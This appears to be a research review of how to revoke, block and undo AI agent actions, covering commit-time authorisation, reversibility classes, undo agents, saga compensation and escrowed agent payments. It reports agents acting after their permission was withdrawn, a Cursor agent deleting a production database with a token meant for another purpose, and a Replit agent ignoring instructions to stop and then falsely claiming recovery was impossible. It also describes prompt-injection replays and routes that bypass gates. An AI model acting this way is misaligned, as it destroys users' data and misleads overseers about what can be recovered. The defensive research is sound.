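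| Justification | Is the approval live? | Does it name the current version? | Does it authorise the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes | No |

A service that checks each condition separately would find that approval 3 is live and that the statement issued with approval 4 names the current version. Both findings are correct and current, so the service would make the change, even though no live approval covers the ticket as it now stands.

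The difference is one of logical order. The faulty check asks whether each condition is met by some justification *J*, while the correct check asks whether some *J* meets every condition:

faulty: for every condition, there is a *J* that meets it

correct: there is a *J* that meets every condition

To enforce the correct version, the service requires each signed statement to name the justification it belongs to, and refuses to combine statements from different justifications. Santos-Grueiro gave a computer-checked proof that this works if the issuers are honest and never reuse an identifier. The rule blocks no more than necessary. If approval 4 were still live, the update would go ahead under it, even though approval 3 is out of date.

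This kind of mixing appears only in cases built for the study, but simpler mismatches have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about now-fixed faults in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. In one of those five, a queued action ran after the operator had tightened the policy, which closely resembles the release agent's job.

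In the other 12 advisories, nothing had changed in the meantime. The product did something the approval never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user had not seen. Checking that the action exactly matched the approval would have helped, but faster withdrawal would not have. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how common such faults are across agent products.

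### Is it enough to tell the agent?

A simpler approach would be to tell the agent that its permission has ended and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service had no check of its own.

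| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused to answer in the remaining runs.

Notices worked almost perfectly for the GPT and Claude models. The status tool helped only when an agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Sonnet in only 12. When there was no signal, some failures were unavoidable because the agent could not have discovered the change, but every model also went ahead in more than half of the runs where its ordinary tools could have revealed it.

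A notice is useful only if it arrives while the model can still respond. Qwen failed 15 times despite a notice. In 12 of those cases, it had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before the notice could reach it. LangChain, another popular framework, creates a similar problem. The model requests a change, a person approves it later, and LangChain then makes the change without giving the model another turn. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of this sequence, LangChain on its own made all 28 requested changes after they were no longer authorized, while the system with the added check refused all 28 in matching runs. A notice would not help with the queued installation, because the worker that carries it out has no model to notify.

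The study also followed coding agents on OpenHands, an open-source platform, from fixing a bug to publishing the fix. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each worked on two bugs twice. After the agent had read its approval to publish to the production system, the approval was silently revoked. A publishing service that checked only the state of the code repository accepted all 12 writes attempted after the revocation. A service that also checked the approval accepted none, but accepted all 12 writes in runs where the approval remained in force. In 11 of the 12 refused cases, the agent went on to publish to a staging system, for which it had separate permission and instructions, and in the other case it stopped.

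A service that never checks the grant had to accept those 12 writes, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It does show that a grantor can't judge whether an agent had authority by whether its work succeeded, since the code passed its tests in all 12 unauthorised publications. Likewise, when agents changed τ-bench records after losing permission, the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

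### When two services share the decision

Commit-time authorisation is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change, because neither can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a short-lived permission that works only once and only for that exact change. The approval service issues the reservation, and the other service uses it up in the same step as it makes the change.

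The reservation stays valid if someone revokes the approval in the meantime, so a small gap remains. If a reservation lasts for a time *τ* and each service's clock is accurate to within *ε*, the last moment at which a service could use it is

*τ* + 2*ε*

after issue. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a thousandth of a second, that is 1.002 seconds. In tests on cloud machines, 0.3 seconds was long enough for more than 99% of changes that didn't compete for the same record. A gap that short is a great improvement on a job that runs 25 minutes after the company has withdrawn the grant.

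Strict checks can block legitimate work. In the LangChain tests, each approval applied to one version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. In a separate test, tying approvals only to the facts that mattered allowed all nine harmless changes that a broader version check had blocked. But someone has to decide which facts matter, and leaving one out could allow a change the approver would not have wanted.

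### Establishing that nothing is left

Commit-time authorisation allows or blocks one action at a time. After discovering the fraud, the company would also want to know whether anything the agent started can still take effect. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for establishing this and call the result "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the source of authority from which a set of permissions derives, in this case the company's original grant to the release agent.

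The company first retires the root, which raises the root's version number by one. After that, nobody can issue or extend permissions under the old number, but work that already has permission can continue for the moment.

Next, each service that could still act on the old permission installs a block that refuses everything relying on the old number. If a job gets through after the company retires the root but before a service has installed its block, that service must produce a receipt for the job so that the company knows about it.

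The company must also account for messages in transit. Suppose the queue sends the installation job and then reports that it is empty, while the deployment service reports that it is empty just before the job arrives. Both reports are true even though the job is still in transit. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message its own identifier and require exactly one recorded outcome for each: the receiving service accepted it as a job it is tracking, refused it, or enforced its expiry. Comparing the number of messages sent and received would be less reliable, because a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out.

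Some of the work may have a second, legitimate source of authority. Suppose one of the company's engineers had independently approved the same installation. If either approval is enough, the job can continue, but only after the system authorises it again under the engineer's approval, for the same operation and with no wider effects. If the company's rules require both approvals, the job has to stop. VERA, the design for withdrawing delegations, lets a shared agent keep working under a second source of authority. Zhu and Wang also address the jobs that the agent had already started under the first source.

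The procedure can reach three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every listed service has installed its block and accounted for all work under the old permission. "Not quiescent" means there is evidence that something is still open, such as a job in the queue. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, but nobody has identified an open job. If the company knows of one open job, the verdict is "not quiescent" even if other services have not responded.

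The company cannot conclude from silence that a withdrawal has succeeded, however long it waits. Suppose an outside service cannot list its pending jobs, block them or confirm that they have finished. It might have no jobs left, or it might have one that will run tomorrow, and the company could not tell which. Cutting the service's connection to the company's live software would still make that uncertainty less dangerous.

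### Tests of the prototype

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and ran it on 17 staged cases. It used local processes and simulated effects, and contacted no real queue, cloud service or agent platform. In one group of cases, a worker had already scheduled an action before anyone intervened:

| Intervention | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retiring the root without a block | 1 | Accepted |
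| Retiring the root and installing the block | 2 | Refused in both |

The prototype also refused the action after a restart and when a second process tried to act on records it had read before the withdrawal. All 17 cases had the outcomes the researchers had specified. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records the researchers had altered to test it.

The comparison supports the central claim that the block at the service is what stops a late action. But there were few cases, all designed by the people who wrote the rules, so the tests mainly show that the software follows its specification. They don't show whether real services could take part. Each service would need to list its pending work, install a block and sign a report of what it had done. The cancellation and revocation messages in current protocols supply only part of that evidence. Until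 services provide the rest, companies that try this would probably often get a verdict of "indeterminate", which might never change if a service is permanently unreachable.

### Earlier effects and unmonitored routes

The release agent installed its first change before the supplier called, and none of the three methods would remove it. Khan's gate cannot recall an action it has already let through, so if a payment has two stages and someone rejects the second, the first still stands. Santos-Grueiro's rule does not protect information the agent has already disclosed, such as the customer records. A verdict of "quiescent" means only that no new effects can follow, and repairing the old ones is a separate task.

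The methods also depend on someone identifying every route by which the agent can act. A tool might bypass SoundGate by writing to a shared folder that another program acts on, unless the operating system also prevents this. Commit-time authorisation does not apply to changes that bypass the protected service. The verdict in Zhu and Wang's procedure covers only listed services, so it could be correct for all of them while a job waits on an unlisted server.

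The company can start its own list from the logs of services that accepted the release agent's token. Any of these services might have pending work from the agent or might have passed some on, so the company should check where each one sent requests. It should pause deployments while it checks, because a queued installation is quick to delete before minute 45 but may be impossible to reverse afterwards.

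## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone, and how completely?

The company could remove the release agent's first installation and restore the software exactly only if it met Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions: it has a full record of the earlier state, it can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

| Action | Is there a full record of the earlier state? | Who can write it back? | Has an outsider seen or acted on the change? | Likely result |
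|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a private file | Yes, if someone saved a copy | The file's owner | Usually not | Exact restoration |
| Deleted database | Only if a backup survived | The owner or the hosting company | Yes, if customers needed it meanwhile | The data, but not the lost time |
| Changed access right | Yes, if someone noted the old setting | An administrator | Yes, if an outsider used the new access | The old setting |
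| Sent message | Yes, but it doesn't help | Nobody | Yes, once it reaches the recipient | A correction |
| Disclosed data | Yes, but it doesn't help | Nobody | Yes | Notices and help for the people concerned |

An administrator can usually reverse a change to access rights in seconds, unless the agent has removed their power to do so. Ash may have done this when it reassigned administrative access for someone posing as its owner.

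### The five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into five classes, so that software can decide before each tool call whether the agent may go ahead.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1 | Meets all three conditions for restoration | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
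| R2 | A known later action makes up for it at a limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Sending data to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

A call takes the class of its most serious effect, and the software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. A grantor can lower the class of some actions, but not disclosures, by saving the earlier state first. For example, the system can treat an edit to a private file as R1 if it confirms that it has a copy. If the copy fails, the edit keeps its higher class.

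The researchers applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They rated 333 tools as R0. Of the other 203, they rated 115 (more than half) as R4 and only 31 as R1. These figures count the available tools, not how often agents use them, so the share of an agent's changes that are irreversible may differ.

The ratings are also drafts, which the researchers wrote with help from an AI. Sufi, one of the researchers, later reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's exactly for 75 of the 148 tools (50.7%) and were higher for 67.

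The sample somewhat overstates the disagreement because it included every R1 and R2 tool, and those were the hardest to agree on. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise agreement to about 74%. But the disagreement is greatest for R1 tools, where a mistake would matter most because the suggested rules would let an agent use them without asking. Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 R1 ratings and put the other 30 tools in a higher class.

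### What a reversibility gate would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi next applied their gate to records of 2,158 earlier agent runs, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 949 contained planted text meant to redirect the agent, and the other 1,209 were ordinary tasks. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could link 29 of those to a particular action.

The gate requires a person's approval before any action rated R2 or higher. It also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the gate rates every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

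| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in the 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility gate that treats web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate paused 11 more attack actions than the rule of asking before every write, with only nine more pauses in ordinary work. All 11 came from tasks on Slack, a workplace chat platform. The gate paused them only because it treated a web visit as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Without that assumption, the gate did almost exactly what the simpler rule does. The classes themselves therefore added little here, though they might add more in a system that saves copies of most things before an agent changes them.

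Both rules would interrupt people often. Of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the gate without a pause. Someone who has to approve actions in about 85% of successful tasks may start approving them without reading them. A replay can't show whether that would happen, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### When restoring a snapshot destroys later work

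The eight tests in which restoring a saved file erased a colleague's work were part of a larger comparison. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit, each on four versions of a text file. The first restores the whole saved file. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did, and otherwise leaves the current file unchanged. The third compares the saved, edited and current versions and is meant to remove only the agent's edit.

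| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Refuses | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Refuses | Refuses |

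All four versions of the file gave the same result in every case. Merging worked best when the edits were in different places. When they overlapped, refusing was better because software could not determine which words the colleague would want to keep.

Trying to undo an agent's change in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, can undo a colleague's change instead. In one case, an agent saved a change, called a commit, and a colleague then added another on top. The usual undo command steps back by one commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

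The undo command also failed when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. It restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. The registry had rated this tool R1, so the experiment showed that the rating was missing a condition.

The researchers found a similar problem in SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. This returned the database to its exact original state but also erased the colleague's row. A test that only compared the database before the agent acted and after the undo would have counted this as a perfect restoration.

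A safer way to undo a changed value is to restore the old one only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. This preserved a colleague's change to another row. When the colleague had changed the same row, the command did nothing, so the colleague's value remained.

Refusing to restore leaves the agent's change in place until someone decides what to do, which is acceptable if the change is a badly written paragraph but not if it is malicious software. The release agent's company should therefore save a copy of the current system, reinstall the earlier software immediately, and then recover any legitimate later work from the copy. People and agents took turns in the experiments, so the results don't show what happens when someone is typing while the restoration runs.

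### Compensation in reverse order

When a grantor can't restore the earlier state, it may be able to compensate for the action instead. If an agent has taken several steps, the order of compensation matters. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the saga pattern of steps (*T*) and counter-steps (*C*) to groups of AI agents. If a task has *n* steps and the system has to reverse all of them, the full sequence is

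*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, *C*ₙ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

In one example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. It works backwards because later bookings depend on earlier ones, such as hotel dates that depend on when the flight lands. It also records these dependencies so that it can replan only the part of the trip affected by the failure.

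The traveller doesn't end up where they started, since the airline and the hotel may charge cancellation fees. The counter-steps also expire. A hotel booking that costs nothing to cancel on Monday may be impossible to cancel by Wednesday. SagaLLM therefore stores booking references, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the language model, which might lose track of them during a long task. (Whether a refund can make up for a payment is a separate problem that depends on how the money moved.)

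Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems, such as getting a family to Thanksgiving dinner after one person's flight is delayed. When Claude 3.7 replanned on its own, its plan left the oven unattended and scheduled dinner half an hour late, although the instructions ruled out both. This supports keeping constraints in a separate record. But cancelling part of a schedule on paper has no real-world consequences, so the tests provide little evidence of how well SagaLLM would cancel real bookings.

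Compensation also requires knowing which steps took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do when a service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees only an error. If the agent tries again, it may charge a customer twice, and if it gives up, it may leave a booking that nobody cancels.

Agents attempted each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. They completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In tasks they had completed normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of all trials.

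A service can catch such repeats if every attempt carries the same identifier, as SoundGate requires. On the three tasks whose services supported this, agents that succeeded under normal conditions always recovered from faults without duplicating anything. Most of the other services ignored the identifier, so across all 12 tasks the method still produced duplicates in 45.4% of trials. The main study used two small Llama models, but smaller tests with newer commercial models also found a gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as another danger, but they did not test it.

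### An agent whose job is to undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system in which AI agents repair failures in cloud services, and a separate undo agent reverses repairs that make things worse. Before each attempt, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands while the system locks out its other agents. Afterwards, the system calculates how serious the failure now is:

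*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × lost machines

where each *w* is a weight. If *μ* is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one example, a software upgrade raises *μ* from 15 to 22 partway through but brings it down to 11 by the end, so the system keeps it. A faulty version raises *μ* to 30, and the undo agent returns the system to 15.

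The undo agent works through a list of recorded changes without making judgements, so a language model can't decide to skip a step. STRATUS also refuses any command that it can't reverse, or replaces it with one that it can. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to backup storage.

Chen and colleagues tested whether undoing failed repairs helps, using GPT-4o on 13 repair problems. The full system solved nine. A version that tried again without undoing its failed repairs solved three, and a version that tried only once solved two. The sample is small, but the difference is large and makes sense, since each failed repair left more for the next one to fix.

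The lock prevents STRATUS's own agents from overwriting one another's work, but the design assumes that nobody else is making changes, which would be hard to guarantee for a shop whose customers place orders all day. The undo agent also can't reverse effects outside the system. *μ* counts only visible faults, so an agent that quietly copied customer records would trigger no alert, and STRATUS would keep the agent's changes.

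### Looking for an undo before acting

STRATUS relies on undoing bad changes after the fact, whereas *POLAR* describes a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it. A person first labels each tool with the actions that could reverse it or make up for it. An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1, one that can only be compensated for scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. If undoing takes several steps, the weakest step sets the score:

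*φ*(sequence) = the lowest *φ* of any step

The gate blocks anything below 0.80. In tests of six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, it raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks with the gate. On retail tasks, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately ask for, and the score of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

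Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. No airline action had an exact inverse, so a version of the gate that recognised only exact inverses blocked almost every change. It still raised Qwen3-8B's score by about as much as the full gate did (0.087 compared with 0.080). The task score also doesn't measure harm, so the study doesn't show how many damaging actions the gate prevented.

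POLAR never carries out the undo it finds, so its labels might be wrong without anyone noticing. STRATUS's records are better evidence because they show what the agent actually changed, but they come too late for an action that can't be undone. A grantor could use both, gating irreversible actions and recording the changes made by the rest. Asking a person instead of refusing outright would probably also have allowed many of the retail returns to go through. POLAR includes this option but reports no reliable results for it.

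### Restoring an agent's checkpoint

Many agent systems save checkpoints, copies of the agent's working state that it can return to after an error. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes what the agent has in its context from what it has changed in the world. The system can always delete the later part of the agent's context, but deleting the record of an email the agent sent doesn't unsend it.

Restoring a checkpoint can even make matters worse. An agent restored to a point before it paid a bill has no record of the payment and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence, which prevents such repeats by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects. This record must be kept outside the agent's own memory so that it survives the restoration.

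*Revisable by Design* is mainly about users who change their minds while an agent is working. It recommends going back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly reversed, and keeping everything the agent did before that point. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. If the conflicting action was irreversible, no method could fully satisfy the new instructions, however capable the model.

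### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, customers and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live production database these companies relied on. PocketOS's founder gave a first-hand account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). Railway, which hosted the database, soon published its own (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

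The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It deleted the volume with a single request, using a Railway token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.

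When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the assumption was false, and nothing in the system checked it.

At first, PocketOS seemed to have no full record of the earlier state. Railway stored each volume's backups in the volume itself, and the latest backup stored elsewhere was three months old. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored the old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect their cars.

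The data still existed, although Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. It recovered the database, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed this.

PocketOS got its data back, but not the time it lost over the weekend. Once customers were working from the old backup, simply replacing it with the recovered database would have erased any bookings made in the meantime, much as a restored snapshot erased the colleague's edits.

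### Delaying deletion

Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour wait before deleting a project, and its dashboard applied the same wait to volumes. The wait would have helped in the PocketOS incident, but volume deletions sent through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway (2026) extended the wait to the API after the incident.

Another customer had run into the same gap eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume through the API, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Given Abdelwahab's description of the off-site copies, this data might have been recoverable too, but nobody in the thread mentions those copies or reports a recovery.

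A 48-hour delay postpones the commit point, so the owner can cancel the deletion during that time without needing a backup. This is a better safeguard than a warning to the agent because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

Someone still has to restore the deleted volume in time. According to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway freezes the volume and emails the workspace's administrators a link to restore it. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday. Crane noticed the loss almost immediately, but a company that didn't read the email until Monday would have been too late to restore its data.

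Other services allow more time. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days, with controls over who can delete and who can restore. Users can also empty the trash immediately. A grantor should withhold that power from an agent, which could otherwise delete an item and then empty the trash to make the deletion permanent.

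Delayed deletion doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites with wrong values. It also keeps data that the owner may have good reason to destroy quickly, such as records that someone uploaded by mistake.

### A false claim that recovery was impossible

In July 2025, the AI agent of Replit, an online coding platform, deleted a database and then misinformed its user about whether anyone could restore it. The user, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with the agent and had repeatedly told it to stop changing the code. SaaStr's own account reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that this was a demonstration app, though Lemkin had put about 100 hours into it.

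The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post on 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack quotes guidance that a rollback covers database changes, so a user could have checked the agent's claim in a few minutes.

SaaStr describes the agent as having "lied", but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. It may have produced a plausible answer without any information about the real one. Either way, the claim nearly prevented the recovery. If a service allows recovery for only 48 hours, an owner who believed such a claim for two days would lose the chance to restore the data.

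Replit responded by separating test databases from the ones that customers use. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also improved its rollback system and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr adds that the agent gained access to documentation it had lacked. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes because it would have kept the agent away from live data whether or not the agent was right about rollbacks.

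If an agent wrongly claims that it can undo an action, its grantor may approve something it would otherwise have refused, while an agent that wrongly claims it can't may lead the owner to give up on data that still exists. People make these mistakes too. Crane feared that the PocketOS data was gone, and Railway took more than a day to establish that it wasn't.

The best check is to try the restoration before anyone needs it. The release agent's company could have installed a harmless change on a test system, made further changes, and then measured how long reversing the first one took and whether the later ones survived. The company should also keep at least one backup that no agent's token can delete. A rehearsal can't show whether customers will act on a bad change before the company discovers it, so a successful one doesn't justify giving an unverified agent access to the live system.

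## Can money paid on an agent's claim be recovered?

The release agent's company paid 2,000 dollars for a migration that never happened, and it can't restore that money from a backup as it could deleted data. The money now belongs to another party, who may refuse to return it. How much the company can recover depends on where each part of the money was when the real supplier called.

| Where the money is | Amount in the example | What the company can do |
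|---|---|---|
| Unspent budget | 320 dollars of computing credit | Cancel it |
| In escrow | 2,000 dollars, if the escrow has not paid the seller | Stop the payout and take the money back under the escrow's rules |
| Paid to the seller | The same 2,000 dollars, if the payment is complete | Ask for a refund, dispute the payment or sue |
| Computing time already used | 180 dollars | Claim the cost from whoever runs the agent |

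The unspent credit is the easiest to recover because nobody has earned it yet. But if the company bought it in advance, the cloud provider's terms may allow the company to spend the 320 dollars on other work but not to get a refund.

The cloud provider has little reason to refund the 180 dollars spent on computing time, because it ran its machines as agreed and made no false claim. The company would have to seek the money from the agent's operator, whom it may not be able to identify.

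### Immediate payment under x402

x402 is an open protocol that lets software pay for an online service as part of an ordinary web request. The buyer usually pays in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The agent requests something, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent then signs a payment and sends the request again. A facilitator, a service that handles payments for sellers, checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain.

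x402's *Exact* describes a scheme in which the agent signs for the full advertised price and the facilitator settles that amount. According to Coinbase's *FAQ*, nobody can reverse such a payment once it has gone through. The seller can return the money in a new payment, but the scheme gives the buyer no way to force a refund. The same is true of ordinary charges under MPP, another payment protocol for agents. According to MPP's *Refunds*, the money reaches the seller immediately, and any refund is a separate transfer that the seller makes.

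Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A402* that an x402 server can wait for the blockchain to confirm the payment before it delivers anything. This adds to the buyer's risk, because a dishonest seller can take the money and deliver nothing.

This matters little for the purchases that x402 suits best. Coinbase's example is a service that charges a tenth of a cent per request, and a buyer who loses that much can stop using the seller. The milestone payment was two million times that amount. If the company had paid it under the "exact" scheme, the company would depend on the release agent's operator to return it voluntarily.

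x402 also has an "upto" scheme, in which the buyer authorises a maximum and pays only for what it uses. Under this scheme, the company could have set a limit of 500 dollars for computing time, paid 180 and kept the rest. The limit protects the money the agent hasn't spent, but a completed "upto" payment is as irreversible as an "exact" one.

### Separating the promise to pay from the payment

Salesforce's *Payment APIs* separates card authorisation, which reserves money on the buyer's card, from capture, which takes it for the merchant. The merchant can void the payment before the money reaches it. After that, any refund comes out of the merchant's account.

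The extra stages help only if the merchant waits before capturing the payment. A merchant can authorise and capture in one step, and the release agent's operator would have had good reason to do so. A card buyer can also dispute the charge with the company that issued the card. Unlike an ordinary refund, a dispute doesn't require the merchant's agreement.

The Commerce Payments Protocol, built by Coinbase and Shopify, reproduces the stages of a card payment with stablecoins. Its escrow is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and moves it according to fixed rules. A payment operator, chosen in advance, tells the contract when to act. Shopify's *Commerce Payments Protocol* lists six operations: authorise, capture, charge (which combines the first two), void, reclaim and refund.

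| Stage | x402 "exact" | Card | Commerce Payments Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the money | None | Authorisation | The money moves into escrow |
| Pay the seller | Immediately | Capture | Capture, all at once or in parts |
| Cancel before the seller has the money | None | Void | The operator voids, or the buyer reclaims after a deadline |
| Return the money afterwards | The seller makes a new payment | Refund or dispute | Refund, before a further deadline |

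Under the protocol, the buyer signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the terms, so the payment operator can't change the recipient, the maximum amount or the deadlines. The operator also can't trap the money, because the buyer can reclaim it once the authorisation expires. But the contract doesn't check whether the seller has done the work. If the operator captures the payment before then, the buyer needs a refund.

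x402 users can now have these stages too. In May 2026, the project accepted a specification for refundable payments built on the Commerce Payments Protocol (A1igator (2026), in *Add authCapture scheme specification*, proposed it). Under a draft revision by avidreder (2026), in *docs(specs): update auth-capture evm spec*, the seller's server would explicitly request each operation, including capture. A buyer should therefore find out who can trigger capture before signing.

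Paying in parts limits the loss further. In an example from Coinbase's *Payment Sessions*, a product that accepts x402 payments from agents, a buyer authorises 100 dollars. The seller captures 60 and then 30, releases the last 10, and later refunds 20, so it ends up with 70. Suppose the release agent's company had put 2,000 dollars in escrow and agreed to release 500 after a trial migration. If the agent had deceived the company about the trial and then been caught, the company would still have 1,500 dollars in escrow and 320 in credit, or about 73% of its 2,500 dollars. If it had paid the full 2,000 irreversibly, it would have 13%.

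Coinbase's product has separate deadlines for authorising, capturing and refunding a payment. Missing a deadline blocks that action but doesn't close the payment session, which someone still has to void. The buyer therefore may not have its money back even when the seller can no longer take it.

### Three deadlines and a margin

An escrow's expiry time also has to fit the seller's schedule. An airline might hold a seat until 18:00 while the buyer's money is in escrow. If the escrow expires too early, the airline could issue a ticket just as the buyer takes the money back. If it expires too late, the buyer's money stays locked up after the airline has released the seat.

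Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, a draft dated 31 August, propose rules to prevent both problems. They use an escrow like the one in the Commerce Payments Protocol and add three deadlines:

- *t*ᵢ, the last moment at which the seller's system may commit to the sale, for example by issuing the ticket
- *t*ₕ, when the escrow expires and the buyer can reclaim the money
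- *t*ₑ, when the seller's own reservation ends

The deadlines must satisfy

*t*ᵢ + *M* < *t*ₕ ≤ *t*ₑ − *δ*

where *δ* allows for differences between clocks and *M* is the time a payout needs. *M* is the sum of the time the payment operator takes to send the payout, the time the blockchain takes to include it, the time until nobody can reverse it, and *δ*. The draft allows 60 seconds for sending, 120 for inclusion and 30 for the clocks. With the blockchain's final confirmation, *M* comes to less than five minutes.

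Suppose the release agent's operator had reserved Monday for the migration, until 18:00. The deadlines could be as follows, with *M* rounded up to five minutes:

| Time on Monday | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The company signs, and 2,000 dollars move into escrow |
| 17:50 | *t*ᵢ: the last moment at which a completion record can count |
| 17:55 | Any payout based on a timely record should be final |
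| 17:58 | *t*ₕ: the company can reclaim the money if nobody has captured it |
| 18:00 | *t*ₑ: the seller's reservation ends |

If the agent reports nothing all day, the company can take back its 2,000 dollars without anyone's consent starting at 17:58. Until then, only the payment operator can void, capture or refund the payment, so if the real supplier calls earlier, the company can ask the operator to void it immediately. In the first planned deployment, the operator is XDC AI, where all three researchers work.

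The contract rejects a payout if the completion record is dated after *t*ᵢ. This stops the seller from committing to work when the buyer is about to reclaim the money. If the operator is slower than *M* allows, the payout can still fail after an honest seller has delivered. In that case, the draft requires the operator to pay the seller from its own funds.

### Whose word releases the escrow?

The deadlines determine when the escrow can pay the seller, but not whether the seller has done the work. The draft gives four options for checking the work, which suit different goods and allow different periods for a challenge.

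| What releases the money | Time to challenge | Typical purchases |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome that the blockchain can verify | None needed | Digital assets |
| A signed record of what the seller's system reported | For example, 24 hours | Shipped orders, travel |
| The seller's own signed statement | For example, 72 hours | On-site services, custom orders, invoices |
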